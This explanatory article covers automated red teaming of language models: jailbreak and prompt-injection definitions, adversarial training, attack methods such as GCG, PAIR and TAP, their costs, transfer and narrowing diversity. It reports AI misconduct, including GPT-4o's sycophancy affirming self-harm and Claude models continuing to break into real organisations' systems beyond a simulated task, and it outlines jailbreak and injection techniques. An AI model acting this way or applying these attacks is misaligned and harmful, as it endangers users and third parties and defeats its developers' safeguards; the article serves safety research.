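# Finding and repairing safety failures in language models at scale, and why narrow attack methods fall short

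## The loop of finding failures and training them away

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In newer products it can also search the web, edit files, and send messages. The companies that build these models write rules about what the models must not do, and a safety failure is an output or action that breaks those rules, whether or not anyone meant to provoke it. No known training method prevents all such failures, so developers look for them, change the model, and look again, much as engineers do with faults in other software. Deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail is called red teaming. In automated red teaming, a program or another model, called the attacker, searches for inputs that make the model under test, called the defender, fail.

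Unlike a programmer, who can usually trace a bug to a faulty line of code, a developer who finds a safety failure in a language model mostly has to train the model further and see what changed.

### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of chips or more. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another, until the model predicts such material well. Developers then use two other techniques to shape how the model answers people. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example requests with good answers and adjust the weights so that the model gives similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure, often based on human preferences, rewards the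 desirable ones and penalises the others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between this kind of training and testing until the model meets their specification.

Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that uses examples or rewards to show safe behaviour. Its traditional form is refusal training, in which the model learns to answer some requests in full and decline others outright. Drawing on experience at OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the results are brittle, because refusal training sorts requests by their apparent intent and wording can hide intent. In their example, OpenAI's model o3 was given two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the dry, technical version in detail and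 refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

A developer can respond to a failure by making the model refuse more, for instance by declining every question about virology. This can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that a defence that refuses everything is safe but useless. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward instead. Each answer to a safety-related request gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$. A seriously unsafe answer has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets a low reward because $h$ is low, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can get a higher one. Whatever reward developers choose, they need to measure both the failures that remain after a repair and the harmless requests that the model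 now refuses.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and failures nobody provoked

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally describes an attacker who takes a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's answer fulfils the original request. The judge does not see $P_j$, because the transformation may have hidden the harmful aim.

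A prompt injection is an instruction that the model obeys even though the instruction lacks the authority to override the model's real instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report on an attacker model that OpenAI trained, distinguishes direct from indirect injections. In a direct injection, the user types the attack to override the application developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attack is in a web page, document or other third-party material that the model reads while working for someone else.

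A jailbreak is a problem because of what the user asks for, whereas an injection may trigger an act, such as forwarding a file, that would be proper if the user had requested it. To resist injections, a model therefore has to learn to track where each instruction came from as well as what it says. OpenAI trains its models for this purpose on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer above the user and the user above the output of a tool. The models learn to follow this ranking, but no mechanism guarantees that they will. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and untrusted content.

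Other failures occur without an attacker. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, meaning how much it flattered and agreed with users. The model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. A search that tries only hostile prompts is unlikely to find such a failure.

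### Search, judge, repair, test again

The loop has four steps.

1. Search: people, programs or other models try inputs on the defender and collect suspicious outputs. Failures are plentiful. One large competition produced over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial systems.
2. Judge: a person, a program or a model decides which of those outputs really are failures.
3. Repair: the developer turns the confirmed failures into training data. Supervised fine-tuning needs a written-out safe answer for each input. Reinforcement learning needs only the input and a way to score whatever the model does with it.
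4. Test again: the developer attacks the changed model, preferably with attacks that the training did not include, and checks that it still answers harmless requests.

Then the search starts again, because the changed model may fail on different inputs. The procedure is called adversarial training when the developer trains on inputs chosen to make the current model fail and chooses new ones as the model changes.

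Researchers usually measure the first and last steps by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack produces the failure. The choice between attempts and test cases can affect the result more than anything else. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model. The comparison could not show which method was better, because the newer method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest, while the older method collected only one. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries.

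The measured success rate can also fall without any change to the attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026) presents a version of the rate with an adjustable threshold for counting a prompt as successful. Tightening the threshold excludes prompts that got through by luck, which can lower the rate sharply. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries and the rule for counting. Even with both, it doesn't measure the variety of weaknesses found. Two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, as Xu and colleagues point out, and those weaknesses need different repairs.

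### Adversarial training as a formula

The mathematics comes from research on images. A program that labels photographs correctly can go wrong when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what it would mean to train such a program to withstand this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

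Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from. The model's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's change to the image is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change to each image that does the most damage. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing the weights that make this worst damage, averaged over all images, as small as possible. Training alternates between the two, attacking the current model and then adjusting its weights on the attacked images. If the average comes close to zero, practically no allowed change fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one, which is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks.

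The promise holds only if the training finds the inner maximum or comes close to it. This is feasible with images because the set $\mathcal{S}$ is simple, allowing no pixel to change by more than a small fixed amount. Pixel values vary smoothly, so calculus gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker takes a step that way, moves back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if the step went too far, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the search came close to the worst case. Even then, the repair was partial. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, the trained networks labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly but only 46% of small colour photographs.

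Most of the conditions that made this work are missing for text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be altered slightly. The direction of steepest increase generally leads to a point between tokens that doesn't correspond to any text. Rando and colleagues call the resulting search "extremely inefficient and close to random search". There is also no agreed loss function for harm, so attackers maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens with a phrase of agreement.

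The deeper difficulty is deciding what belongs in $\mathcal{S}$. Limiting the changes makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture. If someone swaps a cat for a dog, a program that answers "dog" is correct. A language model should not give out forbidden help whatever the input, which suggests that $\mathcal{S}$ should contain every possible text. But that set is too broad, because a user can type a harmful sentence and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful text without exposing a weakness worth repairing. Nobody has found a natural way to separate such inputs from those that expose real weaknesses.

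In practice, a developer of language models minimises the loss on the worst inputs that a search has found. That loss can never exceed the true maximum, which is the highest loss on any possible input, and training can lower it without lowering the true maximum. Better search narrows the gap between the two. In 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks often came from human experts, but Wallace and colleagues have since reported that their trained attacker finds more successful attacks than human red-teamers do. Still, neither human nor trained attackers can show that no worse inputs remain.

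### An early run of the loop

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the whole loop on a deliberately small problem. They had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. The new sentence was not supposed to introduce any physical injury to a character. A second, smaller model, the filter, scored each continuation for injury and blocked those above a threshold. A failure was a continuation that introduced an injury and got past the filter. The team chose injury because people without special training can recognise it. They repaired only the filter and left the model that wrote the continuations unchanged.

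The filter first learned from about 166,000 labelled story snippets. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each. In the first, contractors manually wrote passages describing an injury until the filter scored one as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got through. In the third, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor made sure that the passage still described an injury, so the person and the tool shared the work of searching for the inner maximum.

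The team then timed contractors as they attacked the filter. The average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals, was:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but the search tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool broke the repaired filter in 26 minutes, not much longer than an unaided contractor had needed to break the original.

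The repair made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final filters each missed two of them. They missed so few largely because of a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. This did little harm here, because the system could draw another continuation, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as well as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions could not replace them with others.

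Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had made the filter more robust to attacks like those in its training, but had not eliminated failures. The failures contractors still found seemed milder, often implying an injury rather than describing one. That impression was based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per filter. When members of the team used the tool, they produced more blatant cases.

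Four months later, Ziegler went further in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under his username. He wrote that the project's original announcement had been too positive. The team had aimed for a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, let an injury through, and had fallen well short. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had produced a grossly violent continuation to which the filter assigned a 0.10% chance of injury. Ziegler did not take this as proof that the method fails, since the models were small and the team had updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. He attributed the shortfall partly to many contractors finding a simple tactic that worked and using it over and over. He also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning the telltale signs of the attackers' examples,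 without necessarily becoming more reliable on anything else.

In 2026, Wallace and colleagues described the same problem in training far larger models. They reported that collections of attacks are limited in size, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in these attacks while staying vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Scale alone has not settled the questions the injury filter left open, namely whether the search reaches enough kinds of failure and whether the repair extends beyond the failures that the search found.

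## How attack methods search and why they do not scale

An attack method is a procedure for choosing which inputs to try on a defender. Methods differ in what information about the defender they require, what they are designed to maximise, and what resources each try takes. Most fall into four families: gradient-guided search over tokens, refinement by a second language model, fixed transformations and templates, and paid human testers. The best-known automated methods date from 2023 and 2024. Their original results are out of date because they concern models that developers have long since replaced, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the procedures remain in use and later methods build on them.

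### Gradient-guided search over tokens

The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed for models whose weights the attacker can read. The input is a harmful request followed by a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens. The search leaves the request alone and changes the suffix so as to minimise

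$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, and $x^{\star}$ is a fixed opening for the answer, $H$ tokens long, in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin that way. Zou and colleagues relied on the observation that a model usually continues to comply once it has started. They made the opening repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject.

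Tokens are discrete, so GCG can't adjust them gradually along the gradient and uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. At each step, it estimates which 256 tokens would lower the loss most at each position in the suffix. It then picks 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best one. The resulting suffix is usually meaningless to a human reader.

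### Refinement by a prompted language model

A second language model can write the attacks instead, in ordinary sentences. This needs only black-box access, which means sending prompts to the defender and reading its answers. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called PAIR, for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. The attacker model receives a harmful request and instructions to find a wording that works. It proposes a prompt, the defender answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the exchange and the verdict to write a new prompt. Neither model's weights change. Each new prompt is an attempt to change the judge's verdict, guided only by the attacker's guess about what went wrong.

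PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each at most three prompts long, so it sends the defender no more than 90 prompts per request. Longer conversations helped little. Success was most likely on the first or second prompt, and in very long runs the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's success seems to come more from starting many conversations than from refining prompts within each one.

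TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, arranges the same exchange as a tree. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted from the original request, the defender answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. The ten best prompts go forward, for up to ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each stage. TAP's two additions to PAIR, the branching and the check for drift, both raised its success rate. Against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but only 48% when the attacker wrote one variation at a time. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and needed more than twice as many queries.

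PAIR's prompts read like normal text, so they are harder to filter out than GCG's. In tests by Chao and colleagues on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, a filter that blocks improbable strings cut GCG's success from 56% of requests to 3%. The same filter cut PAIR's success only from 88% to 81%.

### Fixed rules, templates and people

A fixed transformation applies the same rule to every request, for example by reordering its text or recasting it as another kind of task. A template is a prompt that someone wrote once, with a gap for the request. Both are designed in advance, so neither optimises anything during the attack. Each attempt can take as little as one query and needs only black-box access. Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most successful templates from a public website. On average, a template succeeded on 56% of requests on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4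 and none on Llama 2 or Claude. Many of the templates also shared distinctive wording that a developer could simply filter out.

Human testers start from a policy or a list of forbidden outcomes, and usually use the same chat window as any user. They produce a prompt or a conversation and sometimes an idea of why it worked, which they can reuse on the next request. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that some strategies people discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns, work on many models but do not emerge from automated methods on their own. However, people often miss the unnatural strings that a gradient search finds.

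Combining automated search with manual rewording can be very effective. One member of Zou's team took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each. Nearly all of them then succeeded.

### What one finding costs

With its default settings, GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each:

$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$$

The search runs the model about 256,000 times for each request, whether or not the attack succeeds. The number of runs per success therefore depends on the success rate, and published rates differ widely. Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Zou and colleagues reported success on 56% of requests, while Chao and colleagues found 2%, using different requests and a judge chosen to avoid false alarms. That works out to about 460,000 runs per success at the first rate and 12.8 million at the second.

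Comparing these numbers with PAIR's limit of 90 queries somewhat overstates the difference. A GCG evaluation only checks how likely a given opening is, while a PAIR query requires the defender to write an answer and also uses the attacker and the judge. Chao and colleagues measured running times of 1.8 hours for GCG on a high-end A100 chip and 34 seconds for PAIR against Vicuna, a ratio of about 190.

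Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP in the same set-up, on 50 requests per defender. Dividing the average number of queries per request by the share of requests broken gives the queries spent on each success, failed searches included:

| Defender | PAIR: requests broken | PAIR: queries per success | TAP: requests broken | TAP: queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 16 | 98% | 12 |
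| GPT-4 | 60% | 66 | 90% | 32 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% | 107 | 84% | 27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 229 | 60% | 194 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | – | 4% | 1,660 |

TAP is more efficient throughout, but the defender matters far more than which of the two methods is used. The last figure is rough because it is based on only two successes. Still, the pattern is a problem for developers who want to train on the results, because they need a steady supply of new failures and each successful repair makes the next failure harder to find.

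The table also omits some of the computation, because it counts only queries to the defender. Each query also requires calls to the attacker and the evaluator, and TAP generates some prompts that it discards before sending. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens that all the models involved read and wrote while attacking Llama 3 8B. PAIR used about 74,000 per request. LLM-Adaptive, a 2024 method that they place in the same class as GCG, used 444,000, and CodeAttacker, which relies on a fixed transformation, used fewer than 900.

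GCG can also search for a single suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests at once, and the resulting suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests on Llama 2. Such a search takes up to 25 times as many evaluations as a search for one request, or 6.4 million, but reusing the suffix takes almost no computation. This is more useful to an attacker than to a developer, because a hundred successes with the same suffix are examples of one weakness and probably call for one repair.

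Finding failures also takes people's time, which is harder to price. Redwood Research's contractors needed 13 to 44 minutes to find each failure of the injury filter. Automated methods take people's time too. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) write in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that testers spend weeks assembling attacks, transformations and scoring programs by hand. Their company, Dreadnode, offers an AI agent that does this work, so they have an interest in showing that doing it by hand is slow.

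### Access and transfer

Someone outside the company can't run GCG directly on a model whose weights are secret. They can instead search on open models and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model. In an early test by Zou and colleagues, suffixes optimised on Vicuna and a second family of open models worked on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. They suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. Searching for longer could also make transfer worse. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, a sign that the suffix had started to fit peculiarities of the models used in the search.

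In later tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG suffixes that had succeeded on Vicuna worked for 57% of requests on GPT-3.5, but only 4% on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Mehrotra and colleagues also saw poor transfer. They suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, or that meaningless strings may depend more on the particular model. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports instead that GCG suffixes are inherently transferable, even when the search used only one model and one request. Both findings could hold if a few suffixes transfer well and most do not. An attacker would then have to run many searches to find the few that transfer, which would again take a lot of computation.

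Prompts in ordinary language transfer more often, though unevenly. Of 42 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4-Turbo, 33 also worked on the weaker Vicuna. Of 49 that worked on Vicuna, only 16 worked on GPT-4-Turbo, four on Claude 3 Opus, and none on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their 2026 survey. For PAIR, the success rate on the new model averaged 1.34 times the rate on the original one, and they think this is probably because the prompts came from searches against better-protected models. Such transfer is useful for attacking weak models, but when a developer tests its newest and best-protected model, old collections of attacks will tend to make that model look safer than it is.

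### Attackers that do not improve

How well PAIR and TAP work depends on the model that writes their prompts. To measure how much, Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open-weight models as attackers, after removing their safety training because safety-trained models tend to refuse to write attacks. The 29 target models included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, the team tried up to four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests. A method succeeded on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and each pair's score was the success rate of its best method.

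The team used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, to stand for general capability. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against any one defender, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two models. If $a$ and $t$ are the scores of the attacker and the defender, as fractions, the gap is

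$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the fitted relation for the success rate $s$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = k\,\delta + b$$

The median fit had $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, so an attacker with the same score as the defender breaks 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 80% breaks 71% of requests on a defender that scores 60%. If the attacker scores 60% and the defender scores 80%, the attacker breaks 8%.

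Panfilov and colleagues assumed that human testers have a fixed score of 89.8%. By the same formula, such a tester would succeed on 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 31% against a model with the tester's own score, and 11% against a model that scores 95%. If that is right, a fixed pool of testers will find fewer failures as models become more capable, and a falling success rate is only weak evidence that safety training has improved.

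The forecast is much less well supported than the trend behind it. No people took part in the experiment, and the strongest attacker scored about 62%, so the human estimate lies well outside the range of attackers tested. People also learn from their successes, which the four methods do only within a single request, if at all. An exam score is also a crude measure of the ability to manipulate a model. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects than in scientific and technical ones, though this may or may not reflect skill at persuasion. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, so safety training can make a model harder to attack than the curve predicts. In support of the trend, a curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, closely matched the results on closed reasoning models that were not used in the fit.

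This limit applies to the procedure's attacker model, which a developer can replace. A larger model is not always better. PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 69% of requests with GPT-3.5 as the attacker and on 88% with the smaller Mixtral, perhaps because GPT-3.5's safety training interfered. Developers can also train a model specifically to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

### What the older methods are still good for

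Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven classes by their main mechanism. Logprobe-based attacks, including GCG, use signals such as gradients or token probabilities. LLM-based attacks, including PAIR and TAP, have a language model write and refine the prompts. Shuffle-based attacks make small changes to the text, template-based attacks mutate complete prompts, and strategy-based attacks use manipulation tactics that people designed. Multi-round attacks build up over a conversation, and flaw-based attacks exploit weaknesses of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages.

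Xu and colleagues then tested 13 methods, not including GCG or TAP, on ten models. The newest models dated from 2025, so the results are already somewhat dated, but they show that a method can work well on some models and rarely on others. LLM-Adaptive succeeded with 91% to 99% of its prompts on all five open-weight models, but with at most 5% on four closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. PAIR's success rate ranged from 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 80% on the open-weight Qwen3-235B. ReNeLLM, a strategy-based attack, and ActorBreaker, a multi-round attack, had the highest average success rates. Xu and colleagues note that strategy-based attacks depend on human creativity, which limits how far they scale.

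Researchers who still use the older methods can reasonably defend them for open-weight models, despite the complaint about scaling. Anyone can download the weights and run the same search, including malicious users, so the developer needs to know what it finds. Even LLM-Adaptive, the slowest method in the survey, took about 11 minutes per request on Llama 3 8B, which is modest for a single test. TAP also still works. In 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues used it with a library of prompt transformations in a test of Meta's open-weight Llama Scout that reached a success rate of about 85%. These methods may be enough for a developer that only wants to know whether a model has any serious weakness.

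This kind of search can expose a model's vulnerabilities but can't rule them out. In the survey's tests, LLM-Adaptive never succeeded against o1-mini, but 68.5% of ReNeLLM's prompts did.

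## Why successful attacks cover only a narrow set of failures

A search can be narrow because it finds only one kind of failure, such as the model helping with a crime, or because it uses one strategy over and over. Both problems come largely from how researchers define the attacker's goal, the list of harms, the reward, and the form of the inputs.

### Aiming for an opening phrase

GCG optimizes for an answer that begins by agreeing to the request, and other attacks that use a model's probabilities often have a similar target. Such an opening is a reasonable sign of failure when the model should have refused the request. It is little use for finding flattery like GPT-4o's, because harmless answers often begin agreeably too.

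An agent's opening words can also mislead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained agents to check each planned action against the user's task. In some of the remaining failures, the agent stated that an injected instruction was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. An attacker that scored only the first words would have counted these runs as failed attempts.

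PAIR and TAP avoid this problem because a judge evaluates the whole answer. But the judge checks only whether the model fulfilled a particular harmful request, so the search cannot find failures outside the list of requests that researchers give it.

### Lists of requests to refuse

Two lists are especially common. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench alongside GCG in 2023, and researchers were still using it in November 2026. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a larger one because most earlier evaluations had fewer than 100 distinct harmful behaviours. HarmBench has 510, in four functional categories:

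| Category | Behaviours | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained request |
| Contextual | 100 | A request and a passage of text that it refers to |
| Copyright | 100 | A request for copyrighted material |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request and an image |

HarmBench also sorts the behaviours by subject: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. The contextual and multimodal requests are more realistic than most earlier ones because they are hard to answer with a search engine.

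Mazeika and colleagues wrote the list starting from a summary of the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. These policies cover what users may not do with a model, so the list consists of requests users should not make. This suits HarmBench's purpose of measuring resistance to malicious use, but the list leaves out sycophancy, deception of the user, and recklessness in an agent doing a legitimate job.

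Searching for a different list of failures leads to different findings. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for six kinds of failure that hardly overlap with HarmBench's subjects, including reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, with at least one of each kind. This list also leaves out some failures, such as sycophancy.

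Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure that testing whether models refuse forbidden requests would miss. Anthropic asked Claude models to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration they did have access, and three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued. The task was legitimate, so the right response was to stop on reaching a real system, rather than to refuse the request. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September 2026 it judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

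### Rewarding success alone

Even with a good list, an attacker that learns from its successes tends to repeat them. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, gave an early example. They used one language model to write questions that might draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A classifier estimated the probability $r$ that each reply was offensive. The team compared four ways of generating the questions:

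- **Zero-shot generation.** The attacker simply continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures.
- **Stochastic few-shot generation.** The prompt also contained five of those earlier questions, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with $r = 0.1$.
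- **Supervised learning.** The team fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked, passing over them only once to preserve variety.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the fine-tuned attacker, the team rewarded it more the more offensive the reply seemed.

Few-shot generation drew more offensive replies than zero-shot generation, with similar variety. Supervised learning did about as well as few-shot generation but with less variety. Reinforcement learning drew the most offensive replies. Perez and colleagues expected it to collapse onto a single question, so they added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's starting point:

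$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

With the weakest penalty tested, $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to generate questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Raising the penalty to $\alpha = 0.4$ made the questions more varied but less effective, and about equal to those of paid human testers on both measures.

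The arithmetic of a more recent training method shows how such mode collapse can arise. In group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request. If attack $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in the next update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 of 16 attacks succeed. Each success gets a weight of about 1.7, whether it uses a new strategy or repeats an old one. Each failure gets about −0.6, even if it was a promising first try at something new. Training then makes the familiar successes more likely, and the next group contains more of them.

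*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examines where in this process the narrowing begins. It measures variety by the distance between attacks on the same request in an embedding space, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and expresses this as a share of the untrained attacker's variety. After 12 training updates, an attacker facing a fixed defender had kept 50% of its variety, while one whose defender was also learning had kept 89%. The defender's learning therefore delayed the narrowing but did not cause it. Repetition helped the attacker, because attacks resembling an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those resembling an earlier failure.

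Tava ran each condition only once and never changed the reward, so his explanation fits the evidence, but he didn't test it directly. The narrowing itself is easier to reproduce. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three runs with a learning defender ended with 61% to 63% of the original variety, while success kept rising. But the amount of narrowing varies. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from trained attackers were only slightly less varied than those from the untrained model. Rewarding variety is the obvious remedy, but it has its own problems.

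Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, compared success with coverage for prompt injections. Their attacker, AutoPI, works from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how their text is constructed into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI can write an injection for every sub-technique and refine those that fail, or it can spend all its attempts refining one strong template. A technique counts as covered if at least one successful injection uses it. The target here was an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B:

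| Attacker | Scenarios broken, at equal computing cost | Techniques covered, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill (trained by reinforcement learning) | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one template | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner (uses a library of learned strategies) | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. The coverage figures favour AutoPI somewhat, because Damianakis and Psounis also created the taxonomy that both guides AutoPI and measures coverage. To limit this bias, they had a separate model label every successful injection without knowing which attacker had written it, and they compared equal samples of 98 successes. In those samples, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety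 that does not use the taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat the sweep across all scenarios. The comparison between AutoPI's two strategies is more controlled, since they share the same attacker model and target. With 529 attempts each, refining one template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the sweep broke 42.9% using 31.

### One prompt, in English

The usual test consists of one English prompt and one answer. HarmBench, for example, defines its success rate as the share of test cases whose single completion shows the forbidden behaviour. Such tests are cheap and make methods easy to compare. Tests of agents are much more expensive because each attempt requires a complete run. Because of this expense, He et al. ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 of their 420 test cases.

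Some failures appear only over a longer exchange. Perez and colleagues generated whole conversations and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, an attack that builds up over several turns was one of the two most successful on average. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests went wrong over long runs. One tried to get a phone number, registered an email address and opened an account before publishing a malicious software package.

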